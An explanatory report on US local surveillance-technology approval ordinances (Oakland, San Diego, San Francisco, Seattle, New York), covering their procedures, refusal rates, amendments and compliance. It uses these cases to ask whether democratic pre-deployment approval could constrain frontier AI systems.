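# Can democratic pre-deployment approval meaningfully constrain powerful AI systems?

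## What is public approval before deployment, and how do surveillance laws require it?

A pre-deployment approval rule bars anyone from using or releasing a technology until a named body agrees. Such rules are common. In the United States, a company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, and an airliner cannot carry passengers until regulators certify its design. Expert staff make those decisions, whereas democratic approval gives the decision to the public or its elected representatives. The best-developed examples come from local policing. About two dozen American cities and counties have passed laws on surveillance technology, most of which require an elected council to vote before the police may use it. The requirements and results of these laws help show whether similar rules could restrain powerful AI systems.

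Forms of public involvement differ in how much they constrain officials. At a hearing, residents speak and officials listen, but the officials can still do what they had planned. A standing board or a panel of citizens can make a formal recommendation, which the decision-maker has to consider but can reject. A veto gives its holder the power to stop a technology, while a binding vote requires approval before the technology can be used. Both block the technology if a council says no. If the council doesn't act because it is busy, divided or afraid of blame, the technology goes ahead under a veto but stays blocked under a binding vote. Even a binding vote only determines what the police are permitted to do, and doesn't ensure that they keep to the conditions afterwards.

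For AI there is also the question of when the vote would happen. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time, and it has no single moment of deployment. A legislature that wanted public approval could attach it to any of these points:

- Training, the long computation that produces the model's parameters, or weights. A refusal here means that the model never exists, but nobody can yet test what they are refusing.
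- Internal deployment, meaning the developer's use of the model inside the company, before or without public release. Staff may have it writing code or doing research while outsiders do not know it exists.
- Limited access, when the developer opens the model to chosen testers or customers.
- General release through an app or a paid interface. The developer still runs the model on computers it controls, and can restrict it or switch it off.
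- Publication of open weights, meaning parameters that anyone can download. The developer cannot in practice recall them.

A city council voting on surveillance cameras has an easier job than a body voting on a powerful AI system, because the cameras already exist, other cities have usually tried them, and the city can remove them later.

Approval constrains a technology when it changes what an agency or company deploys, or how people use it. The plainest case is refusal, but the need for approval can also lead an agency to withdraw a proposal or never make one. *Surveillance Oversight Ordinances*, a guide by Restore the Fourth, a civil-liberties group that campaigns for these laws, gives an example of each from neighbouring cities in Massachusetts. Police in Somerville withdrew requests for the video-analysis software BriefCam and for license plate readers, cameras that record passing vehicles'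 plates, times and places in a searchable database. In Cambridge, the prospect of an ordinance stopped a planned partnership between the police and Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera business. Approval can also delay a proposal, alter it (by cutting the time that police keep data, for example), or attach conditions, which count as constraint only if the agency obeys them. A council can also reverse its approval and end a technology's use after some years.

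By this standard, a well-attended hearing that leaves the proposal unchanged has constrained nothing, even if it benefited the people who came. Counting "no" votes will understate a law's effect, because withdrawn and abandoned proposals leave few records. Campaigners can also overstate the effect, since they have a reason to credit their ordinance with stopping projects that would have been dropped anyway.

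### Where the ordinances came from

City councils in the United States normally control the police budget, which should give them a say over equipment. Restore the Fourth describes how police departments bypass this control. The Defense Department's 1033 Program supplies them with used military and surveillance equipment for the price of shipping. Federal homeland-security grants pay for other purchases, private police foundations buy equipment and lend it to departments, and wealthy donors sometimes give it outright. None of these routes requires a line in the city budget, so police often acquired systems without the council's approval and sometimes without its knowledge.

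In 2013, Oakland, California, and its port were planning a Domain Awareness Center, a federally funded control room that would combine feeds from cameras, license plate readers and gunshot sensors across the city. After months of protest, the city council confined the center to the port in March 2014 and set up a citizens' committee to write privacy rules for it. A permanent board, the Privacy Advisory Commission, followed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, considers that board the working model that Oakland's later ordinance drew on.

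Santa Clara County, also in California, passed its law in 2016. On 21 September that year, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and its partners began a national campaign to let residents decide, through their councils, "if and how surveillance technologies are used", according to ACLU's *Community Control Over Police Surveillance*. Officials in 11 cities announced bills that day, according to ACLU's *Community Control Over Police Surveillance Effort Launches with First Wave of Legislation*. The campaign's name, shortened to CCOPS, became the usual label for an approval ordinance, a local law requiring public review and an elected body's vote before a city agency acquires or uses surveillance technology. Chad Marlow, the ACLU lawyer who handles questions about the model bill, later called the approach "imperfect in the same way democracy is imperfect".

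Oakland's privacy board wrote the city's ordinance. This took 18 months, and the council passed the ordinance unanimously on 15 May 2018, according to the City of Oakland's *PAC Surveillance Technology Ordinance*. San Francisco followed in 2019 with a law that included the first municipal ban on face recognition. San Diego passed its ordinance in 2022, after an outcry over streetlight cameras that police had been using without public knowledge.

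The latest count, from ACLU of Georgia (2026), is 26 cities with nearly 18 million residents as of 3 September 2026. It includes New York, whose council cannot refuse anything and whose 8.8 million people at the 2020 census make up about half of the total. The count predates an ordinance that the council of Quincy, Massachusetts, adopted on 9 November 2026. Boston 25 News' *Quincy approves new rules for surveillance cameras, license plate readers* (2026) describes the ordinance as giving councillors more oversight and requiring a public hearing before the city signs with a new surveillance company. A hearing is less than a vote, so it is unclear whether Quincy belongs on the list. It is also unclear whether two other recent laws qualify. Leh (2026), in *Pflugerville City Council passes SAFE Act to regulate AI, surveillance*, reports tighter oversight in a Texas city that had just cancelled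 its plate-reader contract, and *Anchorage Police Surveillance Tools Get New Oversight Under City Ordinance* (2026) reports new duties for the police in Alaska's largest city.

### How a proposal reaches the council, and what follows

Many of these laws are based on the ACLU's model bill, *An Act To Promote Transparency and Protect Civil Rights and Civil Liberties*, whose current version dates from April 2024. The bill requires an agency to get the council's approval before it applies for a grant, accepts a donation, borrows equipment, asks companies for proposals, signs a data-sharing agreement, or puts an old technology to a new use. If the council voted only on purchases, it would often face a system that someone else had already paid for.

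To illustrate the steps, suppose a city called Harwick has copied the law in San Diego City Council's *Ordinance Number O-21762* (2024). Its police want to put forty license plate readers on streetlights in two council districts to find stolen cars.

The first step is notice. The police must hold a publicly announced meeting in each of the two districts and take written comments before they ask any company for a proposal. The practice in San Diego itself is less demanding than this sounds. Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* reports that the police typically hold one central meeting and broadcast it to other sites, each with an officer to answer questions. Oakland also requires an earlier notice. Under Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64*, staff must tell the chair of the privacy board before they seek funding, and the item goes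 on the agenda of the board's next meeting.

Harwick's police then write an impact report, a public account of what the technology does, what it costs and what risks it carries. San Diego's ordinance requires the report to cover twelve headings. Some describe the system, including how the cameras work, where they will go, what data they collect and whether an outside company will hold it. Others require information that could weaken the police's case. The report must list the alternatives they considered, including ones without any surveillance, and explain why each falls short. It must also describe other cities' experience with the technology, including known failures, abuses and court rulings, and include every public comment with the department's answers.

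Alongside the report, the police draft a use policy, which sets binding rules on permitted uses, data retention, sharing and access. Harwick's draft allows officers to search the database for stolen cars and for vehicles involved in serious crimes, requires records to be deleted after 30 days, and bars access by agencies outside the state. San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *A Guide for Complying with the TRUST Ordinance* (2026) advises departments to write the two documents at the same time, so that they can write safeguards into the policy for risks they find while preparing the report. (TRUST, the name of the San Diego law, stands for Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology.) But the police department seeking approval writes both documents, so everyone who later reviews the cameras starts from its account of them.

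Both papers go to the privacy board, a commission that reviews proposals and advises the council. Under an earlier San Diego City Council ordinance, that city's board has nine unpaid members, whom the mayor appoints and the council confirms. The board has 90 days to recommend approval, recommend it with changes, object, or take no position. If it does nothing in that time, the police may take the proposal to the council anyway. Suppose Harwick's board supports the cameras if the police delete records after seven days and officers enter a case number for every search. The second condition comes from the guide, which suggests that the software should block any search without a traceable incident number and that an auditor should test whether it does.

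The council then considers the proposal at a public hearing. The ACLU's bill requires both documents to be on the city's website for 21 days before the hearing. The council may approve the proposal only if it makes certain findings. In Oakland and San Diego, it must find that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs, that the proposal will safeguard civil rights and civil liberties, and that no equally effective alternative would be cheaper or infringe less on rights. Neither ordinance explains how to weigh recovering a car against storing records of where thousands of people drove. In practice, the findings depend on what a majority of councillors will support, though they must vote in public with a written record before them.

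The ACLU's bill also sets a harder test, requiring the council to find that the technology will not have a disparate impact on any community or group. Cities have mostly softened this requirement. The Belfer Center's *Everything Local Surveillance Laws Are Missing In One Post*, Rebecca Williams's April 2021 comparison of sixteen local laws, found that none had adopted the ACLU's language on disparate impact in full and that three did not mention discrimination.

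Harwick's council accepts the case-number rule, keeps the 30 days, and votes yes, so the procedure has changed the proposal but not stopped it. The police can now sign a contract, and under San Diego's rules they can sign further ones without another public review unless a contract would expand what the technology can do. They must come back if they want to use the cameras for a purpose, in a manner, or in a place that the approved policy does not describe. How often they must return therefore depends largely on how broadly they worded the first policy. A policy covering "streetlights in Harwick" would require many fewer return visits than one covering "streetlights in Districts 2 and 5."

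By 1 February each year, the police must report how much data the cameras gathered, which outside bodies received it and on what legal basis, what residents complained about, what audits found, and how much the cameras cost. They must also list software updates that changed the system's capabilities, including ones the vendor made on its own initiative. The board then advises whether the police should continue, change or end their use of the cameras, and the council can modify or rescind the policy. In Oakland, the council must weigh the benefits and costs again, and if it sets aside its earlier finding, the city must stop using the technology.

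The council must approve cameras before the city can deploy them. After that first vote, a use policy in San Diego stays in force until the council modifies it, so the cameras stay unless the council acts. The council's binding vote has then become more like a veto.

As a last step, residents can enforce the policy in court. If a Harwick driver learns that the police violated it by letting an out-of-state agency look up her car for 60 days, she must send the city a written claim before she can sue. The city then has 30 days to cure the violation, which would give it a legal defence. If it does not, she can sue for the greatest of her actual losses, $1,000, or $100 for each day of the violation, which in her case is at least $6,000.

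### Who decides, what is exempt, and who can sue

Harwick's forty cameras would have had a different history in San Francisco. There a department writes the impact report, but another body, the city's Committee on Information Technology, drafts the use policy, holds a public hearing on it and makes a recommendation. The elected Board of Supervisors then votes on the policy as an ordinance. That was the design of 2019, in San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology*, and it still governs most departments. For the police it changed in March 2024, when voters passed a ballot measure called Proposition E. Under the San Francisco Administrative Code as Proposition E left it, the police may acquire and use a new technology at once, provided that they submit a policy within a year. After that year they may go on using it unless the board adopts an ordinance that disapproves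 the policy. Ordinances in San Francisco also need the mayor's signature, or a two-thirds majority to override a mayoral veto. One paragraph thus turned a binding vote into a veto, and a veto that a mayor on the side of the police can make hard to use. (The San Francisco Board of Supervisors revised the same chapter again with Ordinance 284-24, which deals partly with older technology still awaiting a policy.)

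Cameras may not go before the supervisors. The San Francisco Police Department's *Public Safety Camera Ordinance* reproduces separate rules under which the chief of police decides whether to install cameras, after a community meeting and a summary of the feedback. This process gives residents a hearing, in the sense defined earlier, but cameras approved this way fall outside the approval ordinance.

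New York City requires public notice and comment before the police use a new surveillance technology, but nobody outside the department votes on it. The city passed the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology Act in 2020 and amended it in 2025. Under New York City Council's *Local Law No. 56* (2025), the police must post a proposed policy at least 90 days before they use a new and distinct technology. The public has 45 days to comment. The police commissioner then has up to 45 days to consider the comments, settle the final text, publish it and send it to the mayor and the speaker of the council. The amendments require more disclosure than before. The police must now name the product and its manufacturer, with an exception for safety and active investigations, and name each outside body that can see the data. They must also log most transfers of data to the federal immigration agencies.

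Under current law, New York's council can require only disclosure, and sources disagree about why it settled for this. Restore the Fourth says the City Charter gives the council no authority to deny the police a technology, and the Belfer Center comparison also attributes the outcome to the rules that govern the council. But the Policing Project at New York University's law school, testifying on proposed amendments, urged the council to require its own approval of the policies and to add means of enforcement, which suggests that the legal bar is open to doubt.

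| | Oakland | San Diego | San Francisco | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Council, by binding vote | Council, by binding vote | Supervisors, by binding vote for most departments; a veto over the police | Police commissioner |
| Who advises | Privacy board | Privacy board | Committee on Information Technology | Members of the public, for 45 days |
| Some exemptions | Dispatch and records systems, interview-room cameras, employee early-warning systems | The same, plus security cameras guarding city property, other agencies' databases, and staff on federal task forces | Police drones and public safety cameras under separate rules; the sheriff and district attorney can claim an exemption | Office equipment, parking devices, cameras guarding infrastructure |
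| Use without prior approval | Danger to life, or an event of 10,000 people or more | Danger to life, or of significant property damage | Police may start first in any case | No approval needed |
| Who can go to court | Anyone, for a court order; people affected, for damages | People affected, for damages | Residents, after a written complaint | The law gives no right to sue |
| Text | Oakland City Council | San Diego City Council | San Francisco Administrative Code | New York City Council |

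The most obvious gap is the exigent-circumstances exception, which lets an agency use a technology without prior approval when there is no time to ask. Oakland gives staff seven days to return the equipment or get it approved, unless the council extends the period, and requires them to report the use at the privacy board's next meeting. San Diego allows 30 days and also accepts property damage as grounds for the exception, but requires a written report immediately. The ACLU's bill is much stricter and relaxes its rules only in a formally declared state of emergency. Fourteen of the sixteen laws in the Belfer Center comparison had exceptions for emergencies, large events, technical patches or similar cases.

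Most cities already owned a good deal of surveillance technology when they passed their laws, and the rules for this older equipment vary. Under the ACLU's bill, an agency must start the approval process for it within 120 days of the law taking effect, and must stop using it if the council has not approved it within 180 days of submission. Oakland lets departments keep using it until the council votes, and asks them to submit at least one policy a month until they have covered all of it. At that pace, a department with 36 systems could take three years. San Diego first gave its departments a one-year grace period and later extended it to four years, which ended on 9 September 2026.

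The right to sue also varies more than the table shows. In Oakland any person may ask a court to order the city to comply, even if no camera ever recorded them, and a resident who wins recovers reasonable legal fees. San Diego's ordinance allows only damages, and only for people affected by a "material" violation. It also caps legal fees at $15,000, which may not attract many lawyers. In San Francisco the process begins with a letter, such as one from the advocacy group Secure Justice, which alleged that the police had missed the deadline for policies on their existing technology and threatened legal action. The department replied that the technology committee had set the timetable (San Francisco Police Department, 2023). Ten of the sixteen laws in the Belfer Center comparison gave residents some right to sue. A few laws also keep unlawfully gathered evidence out of court, which could lose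 the police a prosecution and is probably a worse prospect for them than paying one driver $6,000. Two laws in the Belfer Center comparison do this, as do three localities according to *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report by NACDL, the national association of criminal defense lawyers.

Drafters have had trouble defining surveillance technology without making the definition too broad or too narrow. A broad definition covers trivial tools. San Francisco had to amend its law after officials realised that the face-recognition ban covered their own iPhones, and Cambridge's surveillance reports included a motor-registry website and the Twitter client TweetDeck. Auditors for the City and County of San Francisco, in *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025), criticised the law for imposing the same approval process on every technology regardless of its risk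 to privacy, and recommended matching the scrutiny to the risk.

A narrow definition of surveillance technology can leave out the software that analyses the data. The ACLU's bill expressly covers software that analyses data from other surveillance tools, including programs that track a target or predict crime. San Diego's ordinance, since its 2024 amendment, expressly exempts software that the police use to analyse technology the council has already approved or the law has already exempted. If Harwick's police later bought a program that searched the last 30 days of plate records for suspicious patterns of travel, they would need the council's approval under the ACLU's bill. Under San Diego's ordinance, they could argue that the program needs no approval of its own, and opponents would have to show that it used the cameras in a way the approved policy didn't cover.

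## How often did councils refuse, and what did review change?

Councils that can refuse surveillance technology have rarely done so. The fullest count covers the seven California jurisdictions that had approval ordinances in January 2022: Santa Clara County, Oakland, San Francisco, Berkeley, Davis, Palo Alto and the Bay Area's rail system, BART. Their governing bodies had permanently rejected one proposal in total. They had sent several others back for more analysis or a better draft of the use policy, and had never ordered an agency to stop using equipment it already had. They usually adopted a use policy after comments from residents and outside experts had led to several amendments.

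These figures come from *Surveillance Ordinance Facts in California* (2022), a fact sheet from Secure Justice, which was urging Portland, Oregon, to pass a similar law. A low number of refusals helped the group's case, because Portland officials would have wanted to know whether the law would get in the way of their staff. The fact sheet does not list the proposals it counted. The count also leaves out face recognition, which San Francisco, Oakland and Berkeley banned before any agency had proposed using it. Those bans are arguably the strictest limits any of the seven imposed.

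Officials quoted in the fact sheet found approval easy to get. Darren Pytel, the police chief in Davis, said the council had "approved most of what we've asked for" and that its real goal had been disclosure. Joe DeVries, Oakland's chief privacy officer, said the council had "easily and unanimously approved" each recommendation from the privacy board. In 2025, though, the board voted 4–2 against a contract for license plate readers, Local News Matters reported. If the police and the board settle their differences before a proposal reaches the council, the council's vote will be unanimous whether the board won large concessions or none, so the votes alone can't show how much the review changed.

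### Counts since 2022

The San Francisco Committee on Information Technology's *Biannual Surveillance Technology Inventory Report* (2026) lists 58 use policies, covering 93 technologies, that the city's supervisors had approved by 1 March 2026. It has no category for proposals that the supervisors refused or a department withdrew. Most of the approvals were for fairly innocuous equipment. More than a third of the 93 entries are social-media tools such as Hootsuite, which city departments use to manage their accounts, and many others are security cameras in places like museums and libraries. Only three belong to the police: plate readers, the gunshot-detection system ShotSpotter, and access to privately owned cameras. The city was also using 37 older technologies without an approved policy, 26 of which belonged to the police department.

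Since Proposition E, approval has also mattered less for the San Francisco police. In 2026 the Board of Supervisors considered a policy on electronic tracking devices. The police had already been using the devices on trial and could keep using them without the Board's approval.

Seattle's first list under its 2017 approval ordinance contained 28 technologies already in use. All 28 had completed the council's review by the end of 2024, according to Seattle Information Technology's *Surveillance Technology Community Equity Impact Assessment and Policy Guidance Report* (2025). The City of Seattle's *Adopted Surveillance Impact Report Register* lists every group of them as approved. They range from hidden microphones to a spotting scope that the electricity utility uses to read meters. At one meeting on 28 February 2023, the council unanimously approved six police technologies, including covert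 cameras, vehicle trackers and tools for extracting data from phones. *Seattle Has Ignored Concerns Over SPD Use of Surveillance Technologies, Community Members Say* (Oron, 2023) reports residents' complaints about the lack of oversight.

Most of these votes concerned equipment that agencies already had. Refusing it means taking it away from officers who rely on it, and the council may be blamed for the next unsolved case, whereas refusing a new tool leaves things as they are. A high approval rate for existing equipment is therefore weak evidence of how a council would treat something new. The same caution applies to San Diego, where the council reviewed 54 police technologies in December 2025 and split 5–3 over plate readers, according to *Split City Council Votes to Keep Surveillance Camera Network* (Figueroa, 2025).

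Councils have also approved new and intrusive tools. In February 2025, Cambridge's council approved license plate readers and a GrayKey, a device that extracts data from locked phones. The Harvard Crimson reported that some residents feared the federal government would use the plate data to find undocumented immigrants.

The clearest refusal since the 2022 count was a partial one in Berkeley, where the council renewed its contract with the plate-reader company Flock Safety for 12 months but rejected a $1.4 million expansion. The expansion would have added drones, steerable cameras, an investigative platform and links to private cameras. Stop Flock's *Berkeley Extends Surveillance Contract With Flock Safety but Rejects Major Expansion*, a campaign site's summary of a report by the broadcaster KQED, also reports that the vote followed a leaked memo in which the city attorney warned that Berkeley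 risked $30 million to $60 million in liability. A contract of that size would probably have needed a council vote even without a surveillance ordinance, and the prospect of paying damages may have influenced the decision more than the review did.

### What the amendments changed

Councils rarely refuse, so the case for these laws depends mostly on the amendments. An amendment can shorten how long police keep data, restrict who receives it, or rule out some uses. Some amendments leave the technology much as the police proposed it.

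One of the better-documented changes was to Oakland's policy on police drones. In February 2020, the privacy board asked for amendments to a police report on emergency drone flights because members thought some flights had broken the ordinance. It also sent the draft use policy to a special committee because it was concerned that the police would fly drones over large crowds. *New CCOPS on the Beat* (DeGroff and Cahn, 2021), an early assessment from the advocacy group Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, reports that the board debated the policy at three meetings and the council approved it in December 2020. The police could then buy only drones whose capabilities matched the permitted uses, and could not spend city money on them.

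The limit on capabilities is the stronger of these two conditions because officers can't use a feature that the drone doesn't have. A rule against using the feature would depend on their obeying it. A grant or a donation would get around the bar on city money.

In Seattle, the biggest change came before the council voted. In February 2024 the city proposed street cameras, gunshot sensors and software for a "real-time crime center", which would bring video and other feeds together on one map. It listed four possible pilot areas. The package the council approved that October had no gunshot sensors. Seattle City Council's *Council approves pair of public safety technology bills* (2025) lists three pilot areas for the cameras and leaves out the Chinatown-International District, one of the original four.

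The policy the council approved lets Seattle's police keep footage for up to 30 days. Police officials themselves limited local storage to five days unless an investigation needs the footage, and they could raise that limit to 30 days without asking anyone.

Seattle's review also failed to stop surveillance technology that the city's own advisers opposed. The Community Surveillance Working Group, the city's counterpart to a privacy board, wrote that most of its members did not support any pilot of the cameras and software as described. The Office for Civil Rights also objected, but the council approved both technologies, The Urbanist reported. In September 2025 the council expanded its use of the cameras. Before that vote, it added an amendment creating a 60-day pause because of fears that federal immigration authorities would obtain the data, according to KUOW's *Seattle expands video surveillance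 despite public concerns about potential abuse*.

The expansion got less scrutiny than the original pilot. The crime center had opened only in May 2025, and Seattle Information Technology planned to evaluate it in a report due in September 2026, once staff had a full year of data. In Seattle, a change to an approved policy needs another vote, but the working group doesn't have to write a new assessment. By September 2025 the council had updated five approved policies this way. Such updates can greatly expand a small system even when the council approves every change in advance. One update, passed in June 2024, took plate readers from 11 police cars to 360, The Urbanist reported.

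San Francisco's policy on private cameras shows how broad an approved use can be. It allows police to watch the cameras live during "significant events" to decide where to place officers. EFF argues that this covers protests, and notes that police had already used the same cameras to monitor demonstrations after the murder of George Floyd. Supervisor Hillary Ronen introduced two amendments at the hearing to mitigate the policy, but EFF still considered it a threat to the whole city.

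Some reviews produce better information without changing policy. In October 2020, a committee of Cambridge's council asked for several years of data on how many gunshots ShotSpotter had reported, how many arrests had followed, and how many shots people had reported that the sensors had missed. With those answers, a council could judge whether the system works, which is hard to do from a department's description of it. DeGroff and Cahn cite the request as an example of growing public control. By the standard used here, it would count as constraint only if the answers later changed what the police did.

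### Two readings of a low refusal rate

A council may almost never refuse because it approves whatever the police ask for, or because the police have learned what it will accept and ask only for that. The voting record would be nearly the same in either case.

Proposals that agencies abandon before filing could make the law's effect much larger than the refusal rate. For example, if councils received 190 proposals and refused one, the refusal rate would be 0.5%. (That total is close to what the 2022 fact sheet implies for California, with more than 130 types of technology in Santa Clara County and about ten policies in each of the other six jurisdictions.) If agencies had also abandoned 38 other proposals before filing because they expected to lose, the law would have stopped 39 of 228, or 17%. If they had abandoned half of those 38 for other reasons, such as price, the figure would be 20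 of 228, or about 9%. Nobody knows how many proposals agencies actually abandoned, so the California count is compatible with all of these figures.

Seattle's proposal for gunshot sensors ended before the council voted on it, so a tally of council decisions would not include it. The public comment period ran from 5 February to 12 April 2024, and on 31 May the mayor, Bruce Harrell, announced that the sensors would not go ahead. The Urbanist suggested that a large outcry over privacy and effectiveness might have influenced him, along with the number of other American cities that had recently dropped ShotSpotter. The ordinance gave opponents the impact report and the comment period, but it can't fully explain the outcome, because cities without such laws were also dropping ShotSpotter.

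The sensors at least got as far as a public proposal. Somerville's withdrawn requests and Cambridge's abandoned partnership with Ring may be further examples of deterrence, but both accounts come from campaigners. To separate deterrence from routine approval, a researcher would need records from before the filing date:

- Price quotes, grant applications and emails with vendors, which show what a department wanted.
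- Notices to the privacy board before a department seeks funding, as Oakland requires, matched against the proposals that followed.
- Successive drafts of the use policy, to show which terms changed and at whose request.
- Purchases by similar police departments in cities without an ordinance, offered the same products in the same years.

If the laws deter departments from buying, many should drop their early enquiries around the time they realise they need approval, while departments elsewhere go on to buy. If councils approve everything, nearly every serious enquiry should lead to a filing, and the drafts should change only in wording.

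Seattle's technology office must report to the council every quarter on the technologies it has screened before purchase. City of Seattle's *Q2 2026 Surveillance Technology Determination Report* (2026) lists one technology that staff decided needed a new impact report and thirteen others that fell under existing reports or met the criteria for an exemption. These quarterly reports make it possible to check how staff classify purchases, which matters when so few need a new impact report, but they can't include purchases that departments decided not to request.

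Councils without these ordinances also refuse surveillance technology. The California cities of Alameda, Culver City and San Pablo rejected proposals to buy license plate readers from a company that had contracts with the federal immigration agency ICE, according to ACLU of Northern California's *Californians Are Winning the Fight Against Secret Surveillance*. None of the three appears in DeGroff and Cahn's table of places with laws on acquiring and using surveillance technology, so their councils seem to have relied on ordinary control over spending. Only refusals and changes beyond those a city would have made anyway can be attributed to an ordinance, and no published count estimates that difference.

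### The cities that never passed a law

Cities with approval ordinances are also an unusual group. Of the seven California laws, six passed unanimously and San Francisco's passed 10–1. In other places, similar proposals met serious resistance and did not pass.

*Four Obstacles to Local Surveillance Ordinances* (Fidler and Liu, 2020) covers five cities where bills had stalled: St. Louis, Hartford, Ann Arbor, Miami Beach and Northampton, Massachusetts. Police opposed the bill from the start in every city except Northampton. In Miami Beach, they sent the council a memorandum against it in July 2017, and the bill never returned to the agenda. Council members in Ann Arbor hesitated to proceed without the police chief's full support, which they didn't get. Those in St. Louis were still waiting for their chief's agreement after four years of public debate.

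Mayors were another obstacle, especially those who could veto laws. The mayor's office in St. Louis delayed the bill by at least six months by responding slowly to requests for information, then surprised the bill's sponsors with a rival executive order that would have left accountability for surveillance with the mayor. Northampton's mayor vetoed a bill in 2017 on the unusual ground that it didn't cover enough, though it is unclear whether that objection was sincere.

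Fidler and Liu also found that debate in four of the five cities had narrowed to security cameras, which many residents liked. At a 2018 hearing in Hartford, about a dozen people opposed the bill and asked for more police cameras. In all five cities, opponents described the bills as government overreach or a danger to public safety.

The study looked only at bills that failed, so it can't show how much police opposition lowers a bill's chances. Fidler and Liu acknowledge they didn't examine police support in the 14 places that had passed laws by then. If police objected just as loudly there, their objections would explain little about why the other bills failed. Opposition doesn't always stop a bill. Lawrence, Massachusetts, passed its ordinance in 2018 by overriding the mayor's veto, and overrode another veto in 2019 to adopt rules for cameras.

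Even so, the five cases are a reason not to assume that results from Oakland or Seattle would hold everywhere. Those results could be biased in either direction. Councils that pass these laws are probably more willing than most to challenge the police, so the same law might produce even fewer refusals in St. Louis. On the other hand, a police department that accepts such a law may be one that makes modest requests or has correctly guessed that the council will approve them. A more aggressive department would give its council more to refuse. The existing record can't show what happens when a powerful agency that fought the law has to comply with it.

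### What the official record leaves out

All of these counts rely on documents that governments produce, and *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) argues that such documents are biased in what they record. An agency that consults the public has to show that it did so, so it records what fits its forms, such as attendance, the number of meetings, and comments sorted by theme. A request for a shorter retention period fits easily, because an official can accept or reject it and note the result. A demand that the city not use the technology at all has no place on a form about how to use it. Pandey and Saxena call this the "legibility trap" and claim that it persists even when officials are sincere and run their meetings well.

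The two researchers tested the idea on 22 documents from three cases, using critical discourse analysis, a form of close reading that treats the wording of a text as evidence of who holds power. For each document, they examined how residents' voices appeared, what words described their input, how officials justified the decision, and where the document mentioned the public. They also looked for claims residents had made elsewhere that the official text omitted. Both coded all the documents and settled disagreements by discussion.

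One case was Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which since 2016 has used an algorithm to score families when someone reports suspected child maltreatment. In its FAQ, the county called community engagement a priority and mentioned six project-specific meetings, but did not report what anyone said at them. The "external stakeholders" were agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. Pandey and Saxena found no record in the documents of the scored families taking part. Critics had objected that the tool treats poverty as a sign of maltreatment, but the county's documents never listed that objection as one to accept or reject.

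Detroit police signed a contract for face recognition software in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval. They connected the software to Project Green Light, a network of surveillance cameras. A coalition of civil rights groups fought the contract at several council hearings before it came up for extension on 29 September 2020. Tawana Petty, an organizer, told the council that Detroit was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. The council extended the contract. Councilmember James Tate, explaining his vote, said that victims of crime wanted "any and all tools" that might bring justice.

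Pandey and Saxena see this exchange as an example of the legibility trap. Petty had argued that the city should not be doing this to its Black residents at all. They say the council treated her argument as one preference about public safety and decided that crime victims' preferences outweighed it. In 2021 Detroit passed an ordinance requiring a hearing and a council vote on new surveillance technology. Petty objected that the ordinance let the police define the exigent circumstances in which they could act without approval.

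The Detroit evidence only weakly supports the argument built on it. Pandey and Saxena rely on a report of the 2020 debate by WDET, a public radio station, rather than on the council's minutes. The report quotes Petty's words, so it can't show that an official record lost them. A simpler explanation is that Tate and his colleagues understood the demand and disagreed with it. If so, a better form for recording testimony would not have changed their votes. Opponents lacked a majority on the council, and the software had already been in use for about three years.

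Other cities provide some counterexamples. Seattle posted an assessment that includes the working group's opposition to its cameras, so the demand for non-deployment stayed in the official record, although it still failed. In Oakland, a demand for non-deployment became law when the council banned police use of biometric surveillance and predictive policing, at the same December 2020 meeting where it approved the drones. Pandey and Saxena do treat Oakland as a partial escape from the trap, which they credit to a power of refusal written into law before any particular dispute, a reviewing body independent of the police, a duty on the agency to justify its proposal, and annual reports afterwards.

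They also acknowledge several limits. All three cases are American and had organized opposition. Deciding what a document omits takes judgment, and they did not calculate how often the two coders agreed. They chose the cases to differ from one another, so the sample can't show how common the problem is. Even with better coding, the documents can't show why a councillor voted yes, what the police chief said to the mayor in private, or which plans a department quietly dropped.

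Seattle's gunshot sensors are one clear case of a record disappearing. After the mayor abandoned them, the city removed their files from its public register, leaving a one-line note about the removal. The register still links to reports on the cameras and software that went ahead. Someone using it to study the ordinance's effects would find almost nothing about the technology the ordinance may have helped to stop.

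## Were the approval laws carried out and obeyed?

A council's vote matters only if departments submit what the law requires and then keep to what the council approved. In an early assessment, *Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws. Here's How They're Doing*, law professor Mailyn Fidler (2020) found active oversight in seven of the 14 places that then had such laws. Four were inactive: Somerville and Lawrence in Massachusetts, Palo Alto in California, and Yellow Springs, Ohio. Madison and New York had passed their laws too recently to judge, and public documents didn't show whether Nashville had put its law into effect. The inactive places tended to be smaller, so their police may not yet have wanted anything that needed approval.

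The bar for "active" was fairly low. Santa Clara County, Oakland and Davis had approved purchases or use policies, demanded revisions and completed their annual reports, but Cambridge, Berkeley and San Francisco had so far produced only reports. Fidler concluded that most of the cities were adhering to their laws, but the study examined whether the procedures were running, not whether police followed the resulting policies. Oakland was among the three most complete cases in September 2020, but five months later its privacy board recommended suspending the police department's license plate readers for two years because the department had not produced its annual audits.

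### San Francisco's missed deadline

San Francisco's 2019 law requires the city controller to audit departments' compliance. The city's October 2025 audit covered use policies approved before 9 November 2023 and annual reports for 2022 and 2023. The auditors checked the approval steps for one technology in each of 11 departments, and annual reporting for one technology in each of 12. They chose both samples for convenience, so the results can't be used to estimate the citywide compliance rate. The figures on missing policies are more reliable because they come from the city's inventories.

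Departments had until 27 December 2019 to submit a policy for every surveillance technology they already used. The Board of Supervisors adopted its first policy in July 2021. By August 2024 the city had 53 policies, but 31 of the older technologies still had none. The police owned 22 of the 31, including GPS trackers and reconnaissance robots. The Committee on Information Technology, which runs the process, told the auditors that the number of policies, the need for legal review and a shortage of staff had made the deadline impossible to meet. It granted one 90-day extension and no formal extensions after that.

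Departments that missed the deadline could keep using their equipment, because the law allows older technology to stay in use until the supervisors approve or reject a policy for it. A department that never submits a policy therefore never risks a rejection. The committee's March 2026 inventory listed 37 older technologies without an approved policy. The city may have counted differently by then, but there is no sign that the backlog was shrinking.

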